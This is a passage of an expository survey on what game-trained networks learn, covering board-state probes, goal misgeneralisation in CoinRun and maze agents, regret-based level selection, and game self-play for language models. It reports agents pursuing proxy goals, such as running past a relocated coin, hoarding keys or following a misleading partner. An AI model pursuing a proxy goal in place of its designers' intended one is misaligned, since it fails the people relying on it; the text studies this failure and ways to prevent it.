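The study also casts doubt on whether an accurate probe shows that a network uses the board state to choose its moves. On the largest collections, the jointly trained probes read practically every square correctly, yet the networks were about as easy to beat as before. The adversary that attacked the probe reduced the probe's accuracy but was seldom a strong opponent. When it forced an illegal move from the Lichess network with a joint probe, that move was also illegal on the probe's board in about 98%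 of cases, so the network chose the move even though the information needed to reject it was present.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board state recovered by probing has little causal connection with the chosen move, but they examined only the last layer. Karvonen found the board represented most clearly in earlier layers, and his edits to that representation changed the network's moves. The board could guide the choice in those layers and no longer matter by the last one, so Balogh and Jelasity's result doesn't overturn the experiments that edited the board.

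### One network, two sets of rules

Records can also mix games with different rules. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks like Othello-GPT on 40 million unlabelled games, half of them ordinary Othello and half a variant. In one variant, a player who traps a row of discs flips only the two at the ends, so the middle disc in a row of three keeps its colour, whereas in ordinary Othello all three change. The same list of moves can therefore lead to different boards under the two sets of rules.

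The network represented the boards of both games in largely the same way. Chawla and colleagues could edit its internal board in one game with probes trained on the other, almost as effectively as with probes trained on the same game. The two representations of a square differed mainly where the games' rules often treated that square differently. The researchers also tested a version of Othello with the same rules but scrambled square names. The internal boards for the original and scrambled versions matched almost perfectly after a single rotation of the activations, so the shared structure did not depend on the names.

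The network represents most of the board the same way for both games, but its middle layers distinguish between them. Probes on the first four of its eight layers could estimate which game was being played no better than a probe given only the list of moves. From the fifth layer on, probes were about 90% accurate. The fourth layer computes which squares would hold different discs under the two sets of rules, and the fifth passes this information to the later layers.

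Chawla and colleagues then adjusted these components while the moves so far still fitted both games. Moves legal only in ordinary Othello normally received 48% of the probability given to moves legal in just one of the two games. The adjustments could raise this share to 68% or cut it to 1%.

A second variant differs much more from ordinary Othello. Trapped discs disappear from the board, and a player may move next to any of their own discs. Of 20 million random games of this variant, only about 19,500 would still be legal in ordinary Othello after five moves, and about 19 after ten. A longer sequence that fits both games is therefore almost certain to be ordinary Othello, and the network treats it as such early on. In the fifth layer, probes recovered the ordinary board with 99% accuracy but the variant's board with only 67%. Steering the network towards the variant worked in the second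 and third layers but had practically no effect in the fifth.

Random records can also leave gaps. The longer sequences that fit both games are legal in the variant but almost never appear in its records, much as a pile of four never appears in expert records of the five-stone game. These experiments used equal mixtures of only two games, so they don't show how a network would divide its capacity among many games or treat a game that is rare in its training records.

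### Rules or strategy

Records of random games cover more of the rules than expert records do, but they don't show which moves are good. A network trained on them can at best learn to choose among legal moves at random. Karvonen's network could beat a weak version of Stockfish because it learned from games between people who were trying to win. Expert records, however, rarely show what follows a bad move.

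One compromise is to mix random and expert play. In the five-stone game, records with a random first move and perfect play afterwards contain seven of the nine legal combinations of pile size and move, including the winning move from a pile of four. A longer game would need random moves at later stages too, but the studies don't establish how many would be enough. Training on all legal moves also adds information about the rules to expert games, but it requires a program that already encodes the rules, and the network no longer learns which legal move the expert preferred.

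A defender of expert records might answer that a perfect player doesn't need to represent the whole board. A can win the five-stone game without counting the stones, by opening with two and then taking three minus the number B has just taken. As with value equivalence, the player can discard facts that don't affect the result. On this view, the championship network's low scores for tracking the board are weak evidence about how well it plays.

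However, the shortcut works only if A has followed it from the start. Suppose A opens with one stone by mistake, and B carelessly takes two. Two stones are left, and A could win by taking both. If A follows the shortcut and takes one, B gets the last stone. A player that sometimes errs, or that takes over a game someone else began, therefore needs to count the remaining stones, which the shortcut leaves out. The shortest-route network had the same problem after a wrong turn. No network trained so far plays chess perfectly, so a network trained on expert records will eventually make mistakes that lead to positions those records do not contain.

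## How the variety of training levels shapes an agent's goals

An agent that learns by playing sees the results of its own mistakes, unlike a network trained on expert records, but it can practise only on the levels its designers supply. A level is one layout of a game, such as an arrangement of walls in a maze, and a program can generate as many as a researcher wants. Practice on many levels can make an agent competent on unfamiliar ones, but the agent may still not pursue the goal its designers had in mind, because it can use the same skills to reach the wrong place.

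### How many levels make an agent competent

OpenAI researchers built the video game CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with new levels. The player starts at the far left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle is fatal, and the coin is the only source of reward. A generator builds each level from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same level. It first picks one of three difficulty settings at random, which affects the number, length and height of the level's sections and how often obstacles appear. There are about four billion seeds, so an agent can get a new level in practically every game.

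Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained some agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on a new level in every game. Each agent trained for 256 million steps and then played unseen levels from the same generator. The table gives the percentage of levels in which the agent got the coin, for a small network and a deeper one.

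| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| New level every game | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

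After training on 100 levels, both networks almost always got the coin in those levels but failed in a third of new ones. For the deeper network, the gap between training levels and new levels shrank from 33 percentage points to about 2 with 4,000 training levels, and practically disappeared with 16,000. The small network did worse on its training levels as their number grew, presumably because it could no longer memorize so many.

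The number of levels needed depends on the game. In a maze game from the same study, training on 16,000 levels still left a gap of 12 points, which closed at about 128,000 levels. Agents trained on only 500 CoinRun levels did better on new levels if the training procedure covered parts of the screen with coloured rectangles, and better still if it sometimes replaced their chosen action with a random one.

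### Running past the coin

The coin was at the far right in all of these levels, including the test levels. An agent that looked for the coin would have scored the same as one that simply ran to the end of the level, so the test couldn't show which kind of agent the training had produced.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues tested this by moving the coin. They trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end and reaching it gave a reward of 10. They then placed the coin at random spots that the agents could reach. The agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one its reward was meant to teach.

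Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a pool of nearly 100 million training levels. Even with that many levels, their agent still learned to run to the end when the coin was always there. It earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible, so it seems to have collected coins mostly by accident. But a modest change, spreading the training coins over the last fifth of each level, was enough to teach the agent to collect coins anywhere.

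The raw scores are misleading because agents can get coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, a standard agent trained by Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) got 59.1% of randomly placed coins, while a simple program that always moved right, sometimes jumping, got 55.5%. Armstrong and colleagues think the difference may come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The agents in Langosco's study missed the coin somewhat less often than if they had ignored it completely, so it may have had a weak influence on them.

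Instead of learning to "run to the end", the agent might have learned to head for the wall at the end of each training level. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent went straight through and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. However, its value function gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and these values hardly changed when a coin was visible. The policy and the value function had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, even though the value function's estimates guide the policy's training.

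### Wrong goals in other games

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in mazes. A mouse that always found its cheese in the upper right corner during training went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent learned to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned to follow the colour. The designers might have meant either "yellow things" or "lines", and the agent could not have worked out which from the training levels.

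In the game Keys and Chests, opening a chest uses up a key, and only chests give a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. It sometimes even tried to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory at the top of the screen.

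The change of setting can come from the agent's own success, as in one example collected by Shah and colleagues. In this game, an agent gathers apples while monsters chase it, and can pick up shields that destroy them. An agent trained on games of 25 steps nearly always had monsters around, so shields were worth collecting. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields when it could have been gathering apples. Training on games of 100 steps fixed this, because those games included periods without monsters.

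Another agent learned to chop down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always earned it more reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers removed the slow regrowth that follows complete deforestation, the agent could not recover.

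These games were built to produce the failure, so they don't show how common it is. One of Shah's examples came from an agent that other DeepMind researchers had made for a different purpose. It had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order, and a partner that knew the order often went with it. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in a bad order, the agent followed it anyway and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. It could observe each penalty, but following its partner had worked throughout training.

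The same ambiguity can arise without any reward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ten example dialogues about sums such as "*j* + *o* − 6". In each, the model asks for the values of the unknown letters before it answers. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled sums with one or three unknowns, but when asked for 6 + 2, which has none, it replied "What's 6?" The examples fitted both "ask for what you don't know" and "ask a question before answering".

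Calling all of this a wrong goal requires a way to distinguish it from a lack of skill. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing two explanations of an agent's path τ through a level:

*p*(τ | agent) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) · *p*(*R*), summed over possible goals *R*
*p*(τ | device) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) · *p*(*d*), summed over fixed rules *d* for reacting to what is nearby

If the agent gets little reward but the first number is larger, it appears to be pursuing some other goal. When tested on artificial paths in a small grid, the formula gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading efficiently to the wrong place came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 for a mostly random path. The calculations become impractical in larger games, so researchers usually have to judge from behaviour, as they did in CoinRun.

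### Why the reward can't decide between two goals

Suppose one designer wants an agent to get the coin, and another wants it to reach the end of the level. Both give a reward of 10 for success, and both use levels in which the coin is at the end, so every attempt earns the same reward from either designer. If their agents start with the same network and make the same random choices, they will end up identical after training. At least one designer will therefore get an agent that fails when the coin is placed elsewhere.

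The goal such an agent learns depends on what its network and training method make easiest to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour substitutes that are easy to recognize or that occur more often than the real reward, as keys occur more often than chests. But they could not have calculated in advance that the maze agent would prefer colour to shape.

The two goals don't have to coincide in every level for this to happen. Suppose the coin is away from the end in 1% of levels, and an agent that runs to the end always misses it there. The wrong goal then earns

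0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9

per level on average, compared with 10 for the intended goal. Training could correct the agent, but the average loss is only 0.1, and an agent that sometimes falls into a pit may gain more from better jumping. Real training also stops before it reaches a perfect policy. In CoinRun, 2% of levels happened to be enough, but that percentage isn't a general rule.

### Letting a second process choose the levels

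In the 1% of levels with a misplaced coin, the agent loses the full 10. A process that selected the levels where the agent loses most would use these more often. If they made up half the training levels, the agent would lose 5 per level on average by running to the end, and would have a strong incentive to learn about the coin.

Researchers call this approach unsupervised environment design. It measures the loss as regret, the gap between the reward an agent gets in a level and the best reward attainable there. Low reward would be a worse measure because some levels are impossible. If a wall seals off the coin, every agent gets 0, and a process that selected levels for low reward would keep choosing that one even though agents learn nothing from it. Selecting for high regret avoids this problem, because the best attainable reward in that level is also 0, which makes the regret 0.

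*Generalization through Diversity* (Li, Varakantham and Li, 2023) describes the main versions. The first, PAIRED, trains two agents and a level generator. The generator is rewarded for levels where the second agent does much better than the first, which shows that the level is possible but the first agent has something to learn. Instead of training a generator, prioritized level replay creates levels at random, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest regret for practice. A later method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the levels it keeps, such as adding or removing a wall.

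Choosing levels for high regret can still produce a narrow set. If ten nearly identical mazes all have high regret, practice in one may make the other nine redundant. Li and his coauthors therefore also favour levels in which the agent visits different places and takes different actions. They report that variety alone worked better than regret alone and that combining the two worked best. But they measured competence in unfamiliar levels, so their result doesn't show that variety of this kind would correct a wrong goal.

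### What minimising the worst regret guarantees

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied that question directly. They call a level distinguishing if a policy that is perfect for the wrong goal can fall short of the best reward for the intended one. For a policy π in a level θ, the regret is

*G*(π; θ) = max *V*(π′; θ) − *V*(π; θ),

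where *V* is the expected total reward for the intended goal and the maximum is over all policies π′. Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest under the worst possible mix.

Neither kind of training finds an exact optimum, so the theorems allow a shortfall of up to ε. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and α is the share of levels in ordinary training that are distinguishing.

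The first theorem covers ordinary training. If α is no larger than ε, some policy that pursues the wrong goal counts as good enough, because it loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and so at most α on average. For example, if the coin is worth 1 and α and ε are both 0.01, the agent that runs to the end counts as good enough. If every level has a misplaced coin once the agent is in use, it can lose all the reward. The theorem shows that this can happen but does not show that it is likely.

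Under the second theorem, any policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum loses at most ε on average, whatever mix of the same levels it meets later. The policy can see which level it is in, so one policy could in principle play every level perfectly. The best possible worst-case regret is therefore 0, and a policy within 0.01 of it has an average regret of at most 0.01 on any mix of those levels. This guarantee follows almost directly from the definition, so its practical value depends on whether training can find such a policy.

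### How rare the telling levels could be

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three maze games based on Langosco's, in which they could set the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000. The last column shows roughly how large this share had to be for training on randomly drawn levels to teach the intended goal.

| Game | Intended goal | Wrong goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed with random levels |
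|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese away from the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | 10% |

Choosing levels by regret usually taught the intended goal with a smaller share of distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods taught the intended goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The best combination was ACCEL with exact regret, which a separate program calculated by solving each maze. It taught the intended goal in all three games even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

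Exact regret can't be calculated in most games because it requires knowing the best play for every level, which is what the agent is being trained to learn. The practical version of the method estimates regret by subtracting the agent's current average reward in a level from the highest reward it has ever earned there. This works if the agent sometimes succeeds by luck. For example, an agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level may bump into the coin once in several tries, which is enough to show that a reward was available.

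In Keys and Chests, lucky successes are rarer. Suppose a level has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one there, because it spends its time on keys. If it now opens one every time, its estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, so it appears to have nothing left to learn from the level, although it could have opened two more chests. With regret estimated this way, ACCEL did worse than training on random levels. ACCEL multiplies the levels it keeps, which seems to have made the problem worse, because the biased estimates led it to keep the wrong ones.

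### Levels that the generator never makes

A process that chooses levels can only choose among those it can produce. When the original supply of levels contained no distinguishing ones, the methods in the main experiments couldn't find any, because their small changes to a maze never separated the cheese from the corner or the dish. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried versions of ACCEL that could separate them, and these could prevent the failure even with the same original supply. The designers didn't have to know which wrong goal the agent would learn, but they did have to let the position of the cheese vary and make sure the reward was still right in the unusual levels this produced.

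This is easy in a maze with a dozen objects and much harder elsewhere. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange meetings with a user's friends. The user always chose restaurants, so "book a restaurant" and "arrange the meeting the user would prefer" led to the same action. A generator could have varied the restaurants, friends and times endlessly without producing a case in which the user wanted a video call. Many other conditions stay fixed during training, and designers can't list them all.

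If the training levels leave the goal open, a person can also supply the missing information. Armstrong and colleagues let their agent watch 50 new CoinRun levels without any reward. Their algorithm compared these with the training levels and produced two guesses about what the reward had been for. A person looked at one picture for each guess and picked the coin. After further training on that guess, the agent got 71.7% of randomly placed coins, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent. The researchers present this as a solution to the problem, but they tested it on only one game, and Aligned AI, the company behind the study, owns the algorithm. The algorithm also needed data from levels with misplaced coins before a person could choose between the guesses.

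## Whether skills learned in one game carry over

Practice on thousands of CoinRun levels prepares an agent for new CoinRun levels. Many researchers hope for broader transfer, such as an agent that learns a second game faster because it knows the first, or a language model that gets better at mathematics by playing poker.

### How to measure transfer

Transfer is the effect of training on one task on performance in another. The simplest measure is a difference:

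transfer = score on the new task after the earlier training − score on the new task without it

Transfer can be negative, as the five-stone game shows. Suppose an agent has learned the winning moves, then faces a perfect opponent in the variant where whoever takes the last stone loses. It still opens by taking two, so it loses every time. An agent that moves at random has a one-in-two chance of opening correctly and then the same chance of getting its one remaining choice right, so it wins a quarter of its games. Transfer is therefore 0 − 0.25 = −0.25.

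A language model that does better on other tasks after training on a game may not have improved because of the game. While playing thousands of games, it also practises following instructions, writing out its reasoning and putting its answer where the scoring program looks for it. Researchers therefore need to compare it not only with the untrained model but also with one that received a similar amount of training on something else.

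### From game to game

*Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (Kim, 2026) tested whether one world model can serve many Atari games. Kim recorded 100,000 steps of play from each of 26 games and trained networks of different sizes to predict what happens next. When each game had its own network, larger networks predicted some games better and others worse, although every game had the same amount of data. When a single network learned all 26 games and was big enough to fit its training data closely, making it larger did not worsen its predictions for any game.

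The shared network trained on 2.6 million steps instead of 100,000, so its steadier results may come partly from more data and not from anything the games have in common. Kim also trained policies entirely inside the learned models. Their median score was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the score of the agents that supplied the recordings. Those agents had practised in the real games for hundreds of millions of steps. All 26 games were in the training data, so the study shows that one network can model many games but doesn't test whether it can predict a new one.

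In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) studied transfer between kinds of task. They built 179 visual environments in ten categories, including graph problems, logic puzzles, board games, navigation and old arcade games, and used them to train models that process images and text. Training on categories that exercise varied skills improved performance across a broad range of other categories, while narrow training sometimes worsened it. Both effects were stronger in tasks that take many turns.

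The way the researchers presented a task also mattered, more than the choice of reinforcement-learning algorithm. Adding a written description of the image helped in every environment they tested, and leaving out the rules could prevent learning altogether. An agent may therefore fail to use a skill that applies in a second game because it can't tell what the image shows.

Two projects from 2025 trained on far more games. NitroGen learned to imitate players from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games. Its developers report that, in the best case, this raised success on tasks in unseen games by 52% relative to training from scratch, such as from 25% to 38%. Game-TARS learned to control games with an ordinary keyboard and mouse, and its developers report that it came close to new human players in unfamiliar 3D browser games. Both systems started with a great deal of recorded human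 play, so they are better evidence that skills carry over from broad imitation than from trial and error in one game.

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* argues that training an agent on more tasks in one world is no substitute for training it in more worlds. An agent could learn a thousand Minecraft tasks and still depend on Minecraft's physics staying the same, much as the CoinRun agent depended on the coin staying in the same place.

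### How SPIRAL trains a language model

Mathematics is much further from tic-tac-toe than one video game is from another. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, nevertheless reported that language models got better at it by playing three simple games against themselves. The first is tic-tac-toe. The second is Kuhn poker, in which each player gets one card from a deck of three and decides whether to bet. In the third, a negotiation game, the players trade resources that they value differently. Training repeats these steps:

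1. The training program picks a game, and the same model plays both sides. A prompt tells it which side it is on.
2. On each turn, the model reads the position as text, writes out its reasoning and ends with a move.
3. When the game ends, the winner receives *R* = 1 and the loser *R* = −1. Both receive 0 for a draw. Nothing earlier in the game earns a reward.
4. The program subtracts the usual result for that side of that game, giving the advantage *A* = *R* − *b*. The baseline *b* is a running average, *b* ← 0.95*b* + 0.05*R*.
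5. Training makes everything the model wrote for that side more likely if *A* is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

Separate baselines for the two players correct for their unequal positions. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.3 and the second −0.3, a win counts for about 0.7 when the model moves first and 1.3 when it moves second. Without separate baselines, the models soon stopped writing out their reasoning, and their accuracy in mathematics fell from 35% to 12% about 150 steps into training.

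The training contained no mathematics problems. Liu and colleagues tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks, a set of graduate-level science questions and a broad knowledge test. The table gives the average over all eight. The imitation models trained on 25,000 winning games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had played against itself.

| Model | Before | After imitating game records | After self-play | Gain from self-play |
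|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 | +10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 | +10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 | +1.4 |

All five models improved, and self-play beat imitation on average for each of them. But only the base models, which have learned to continue text but have had little training in answering questions, improved a lot. The last two models, which had already learned to follow instructions or to reason at length, gained little. Games may therefore work partly by teaching a base model to use abilities it already has, which other kinds of training can also do.

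### Whether each game teaches a different skill

Liu and colleagues claim that tic-tac-toe develops spatial reasoning, Kuhn poker develops reasoning about probabilities, and negotiation develops strategic planning. To test this, they trained one specialist model on each game and had the specialists play each other at games that none of them had seen. The tic-tac-toe specialist did best at Snake, a game about moving around a board, winning 56% of its games against the other two. The poker specialist won 92% at Pig Dice, a game about when to stop rolling, and the negotiation specialist won 56% at a game of deception.

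However, the differences nearly disappear when all the specialists play the same outside opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash:

| Model | Snake | Pig Dice | Truth and Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.8% | 0.2% | 49.6% |
| Tic-tac-toe specialist | 28.1% | 97.6% | 79.9% |
| Poker specialist | 27.7% | 98.8% | 81.6% |
| Negotiation specialist | 26.4% | 98.6% | 82.8% |
| Trained on all three games | 31.6% | 99.8% | 84.0% |
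| Instruction-tuned model, no game training | 25.2% | 97.6% | 75.5% |

Each specialist still scored highest where the theory predicts, but by at most two percentage points. Training on any one of the games gave the base model most of the improvement. The instruction-tuned model did almost as well without training on any of them, so learning to follow the rules and give a valid answer probably accounts for much of the improvement.

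The reasoning benchmark results support the same conclusion. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score by more than nine points, to 43.4. Training on all three games raised it to 44.5, only about one point higher.

Liu and colleagues also looked for habits that the model might carry from games to mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. In a typical Kuhn poker calculation, it compared folding the lowest card, which loses one chip, with calling a bet, which is certain to lose two. The shared habits make transfer plausible, but working through cases is also a standard method in mathematics, so using it in solutions doesn't show that the model learned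 it from poker.

### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the result

A model can win at poker by remembering that a king beats a queen, which is useless in algebra. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, argue that SPIRAL can't distinguish this from more general reasoning because it rewards only the result of the game. They have GPT-4 read a sample of the games and score the model's reasoning, then change the advantage to

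*A*′ = *A* · φ + 0.2ψ.

The factor φ runs from 0 to 1 and is high if the reasoning uses general concepts, a clear structure and explicit principles. The term ψ runs from −1 to 1 and is high if the reasoning gets deeper during the game, responds to the opponent and builds on earlier conclusions. If a win has *A* = 0.7, reasoning that relies on kings and queens (φ = 0) gets nothing from the result, while reasoning that works through the cases (φ = 1) gets the full 0.7.

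Oddly, the formula applies the full penalty for a loss, such as *A* = −1.3, to the general reasoning and none of it to the game-specific reasoning. Only the smaller ψ term can offset this.

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with Stratagem on SPIRAL's three games and also ran SPIRAL themselves. Across the eight benchmarks that both papers use, the base model averaged 33.1, SPIRAL 37.5 and Stratagem 43.3. SPIRAL therefore gained 4.4 points in this run, compared with the 10.5 that Liu and colleagues reported, and Stratagem finished slightly below SPIRAL's original score of 44.5. Differences in computing power may explain some of the gap in SPIRAL's results. Liu and colleagues used eight H100 chips for about 25 hours, while Feng and colleagues report about 30 GPU-hours on two older A100s.

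Stratagem's most striking result was doubling accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 10% to 20%. The test has only 30 questions, so the model got six right instead of three. When Feng and colleagues tried five values in place of 0.2 in the formula, accuracy on this test varied between 10% and 23% with no steady pattern. SPIRAL's original evaluation on this test averaged over 32 answers to each question, so its score depends less on luck.

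Human raters who didn't know which model had played each game scored Stratagem's reasoning as more abstract than SPIRAL's (4.1 against 3.2 out of 5). This shows that Stratagem learned to reason in the style GPT-4 rewarded, but it is weaker evidence that this style caused the gains in mathematics. Part of the training signal also comes from GPT-4, a stronger model, instead of the game.

### Learning from expert players

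A language model that learns tic-tac-toe by playing itself learns from a weak player. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) instead trained a separate expert for each of four board games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello. They used an algorithm based on MuZero. Each expert searched ahead from a position and recorded its preferred move, an alternative and likely replies. A program checked these lines of play against the rules and turned them into written explanations.

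The language model received only the position and the legal moves, and wrote its own answer. A frozen copy of the model also received the expert's explanation, and predicted the next word at each point in that answer. Training moved the first model's predictions towards the copy's. A fifth of the examples were questions about the board itself, such as which squares were occupied or what a move would change.

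Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6, and its share of wins in unfamiliar board games rose from 15% to 45%. When Molfetta and colleagues replaced the search-based experts with a bot that followed a few fixed rules, the mathematics score still rose to 33.9, so the search accounts for less than three of the 12.5 points gained. Llama-3.1-8B improved slightly at the unfamiliar games but not at all in mathematics, so a model can get better at games without getting better at mathematics.

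### Generating more games

SPIRAL's developers had to choose suitable games by hand. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has a language model write them. Fixed code assigns the reward and controls what each player can see, so the language model can't accidentally break these parts. The model writes only the rest, such as the code that determines which moves are legal and who has won. A second model then programs the same game from the same description without seeing the first version. If the two programs produce different results, the system rejects the game. This process added 26 games to SPIRAL's three, and changes to their rules, sizes and notation produced 336 variants.

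With so many variants, SPIRAL's running averages would rest on very few games each. GameSmith therefore combines two estimates of the usual result,

*b* = (*K* · *y* + 4*m*) / (*K* + 4),

where *y* is the average result of the *K* other recent plays of the same game from the same side, and *m* is a prediction based on how similar games have gone. If four other plays average 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3. The system also takes into account how good the position was when the model chose its move.

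Before this self-play stage, the model learns by imitating games that the larger Qwen3-32B played against itself. Imitation produced most of the improvement. It raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score over 13 benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5, and self-play then raised it to 64.9. Across four models, self-play added 0.3 to 2.8 points.

As a control, Li's team also had the same teacher solve ordinary logic, tracking and mathematics problems, and trained the models on an equal amount of text from those solutions. The table shows this control beside Molfetta's rule-following bot. The two studies used different benchmarks, so only scores within a row are comparable.

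| Study | Model | Before | After training on games | After the control training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molfetta and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 36.6 | 33.9 |
| Molfetta and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 48.3 | 51.4 | 51.0 |
| Molfetta and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 74.9 | 75.0 | 74.9 |
| Molfetta and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 19.2 | 19.3 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 62.5 | 60.8 |
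| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 70.3 | 67.2 |
| Li and colleagues | Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 47.9 | 53.7 |
| Li and colleagues | GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 65.1 | 61.8 |

Control training also produced most of the gain on Qwen3-4B-Base. Imitation training on GameSmith's games added 17 points, and training on ordinary problems added about 15. For Mistral, ordinary problems worked much better than games, and SPIRAL's three games lowered its score slightly, to 42.7. Games still have a practical advantage because a game program works out the winner itself, while the ordinary problems came from collections with known answers.

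Another control removed the reasoning from GameSmith's examples and kept only the final moves. Qwen3-4B-Base's score fell to 28.8, well below where it started, so learning the answer format isn't enough to explain the gains. But these examples also teach a model to answer without reasoning, so the control doesn't show how much practising the format would help a model that still reasons.

The variety of games mattered more than the number of games played. With the amount of play held constant, training on 4 families of games gave an average score of 59.1, and training on 23 gave 63.5. With all 29 families, the score reached 62.3 after about 1,000 recorded games and then levelled off. Molfetta and colleagues found a similar benefit when they changed the rules of existing games, which raised the average mathematics score from 36.6 to 39.2. Both results fit the argument for more worlds, although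 the second suggests that changing one rule of an existing game can be enough to create a new world.

### Whether uninformative rewards would do as well

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that a model can improve at mathematics even when its rewards are meaningless. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its score on a standard benchmark rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards. They suggest that the training strengthened useful habits the model already had, such as working through a problem in code. Random rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models, which lacked these habits.

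This is a serious problem for research on games because so much of it uses Qwen models. In Liu's study, the two Qwen base models gained the most. The result for Octothinker, a Llama model with extra training in mathematics, is better evidence against the objection because it still gained eight points. But the extra training may have made its behavior similar to that of the Qwen models.

Liu and colleagues address the objection by comparing opponents. The model collapsed when trained against an opponent that moved at random, and it improved less against fixed language models than through self-play. If any reward were enough, the choice of opponent should matter less.

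These comparisons don't settle the matter, because sensible moves still win more often against a random opponent, so the reward is not random. Once the model wins nearly every game, *R* − *b* is close to zero and the model has little left to learn from. *R* − *b* was also close to zero early in training against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, because the model lost every game. In self-play, one side wins whenever the other loses, so there are always large positive and negative values to train on, as there would be with random rewards.

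A more direct test would keep SPIRAL's games, prompts and baselines but decide each winner by tossing a coin. If a Qwen model still gained ten points, the rules of poker could not explain the gain. Running the same test on Llama would show whether the result depends on the model. This objection does not apply to the imitation results, because imitation uses no rewards, but the ordinary problems already account for most of the gain in those results.

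## Whether a score can stand for real-world value

In poker and tic-tac-toe, the rules determine who has won, so a program can assign rewards without human judgement. To train an agent to run a city or care for a patient, someone has to choose a number to reward, because no set of rules defines what counts as doing either well.

Some critics of this approach argue that no number could represent what people value, even in principle. Others argue only that the numbers people use are poor, which leaves open the possibility that better ones exist.

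### The case for reward

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue that maximizing a reward in a rich environment is enough to produce perception, language, social skill and the other abilities that make up intelligence. For example, a squirrel that acts to reduce its hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead thieves. The researchers expect almost any reward to have much the same effect. An agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles would have to learn about beaches and tides, and might go on to persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles or build a pebble-collecting company.

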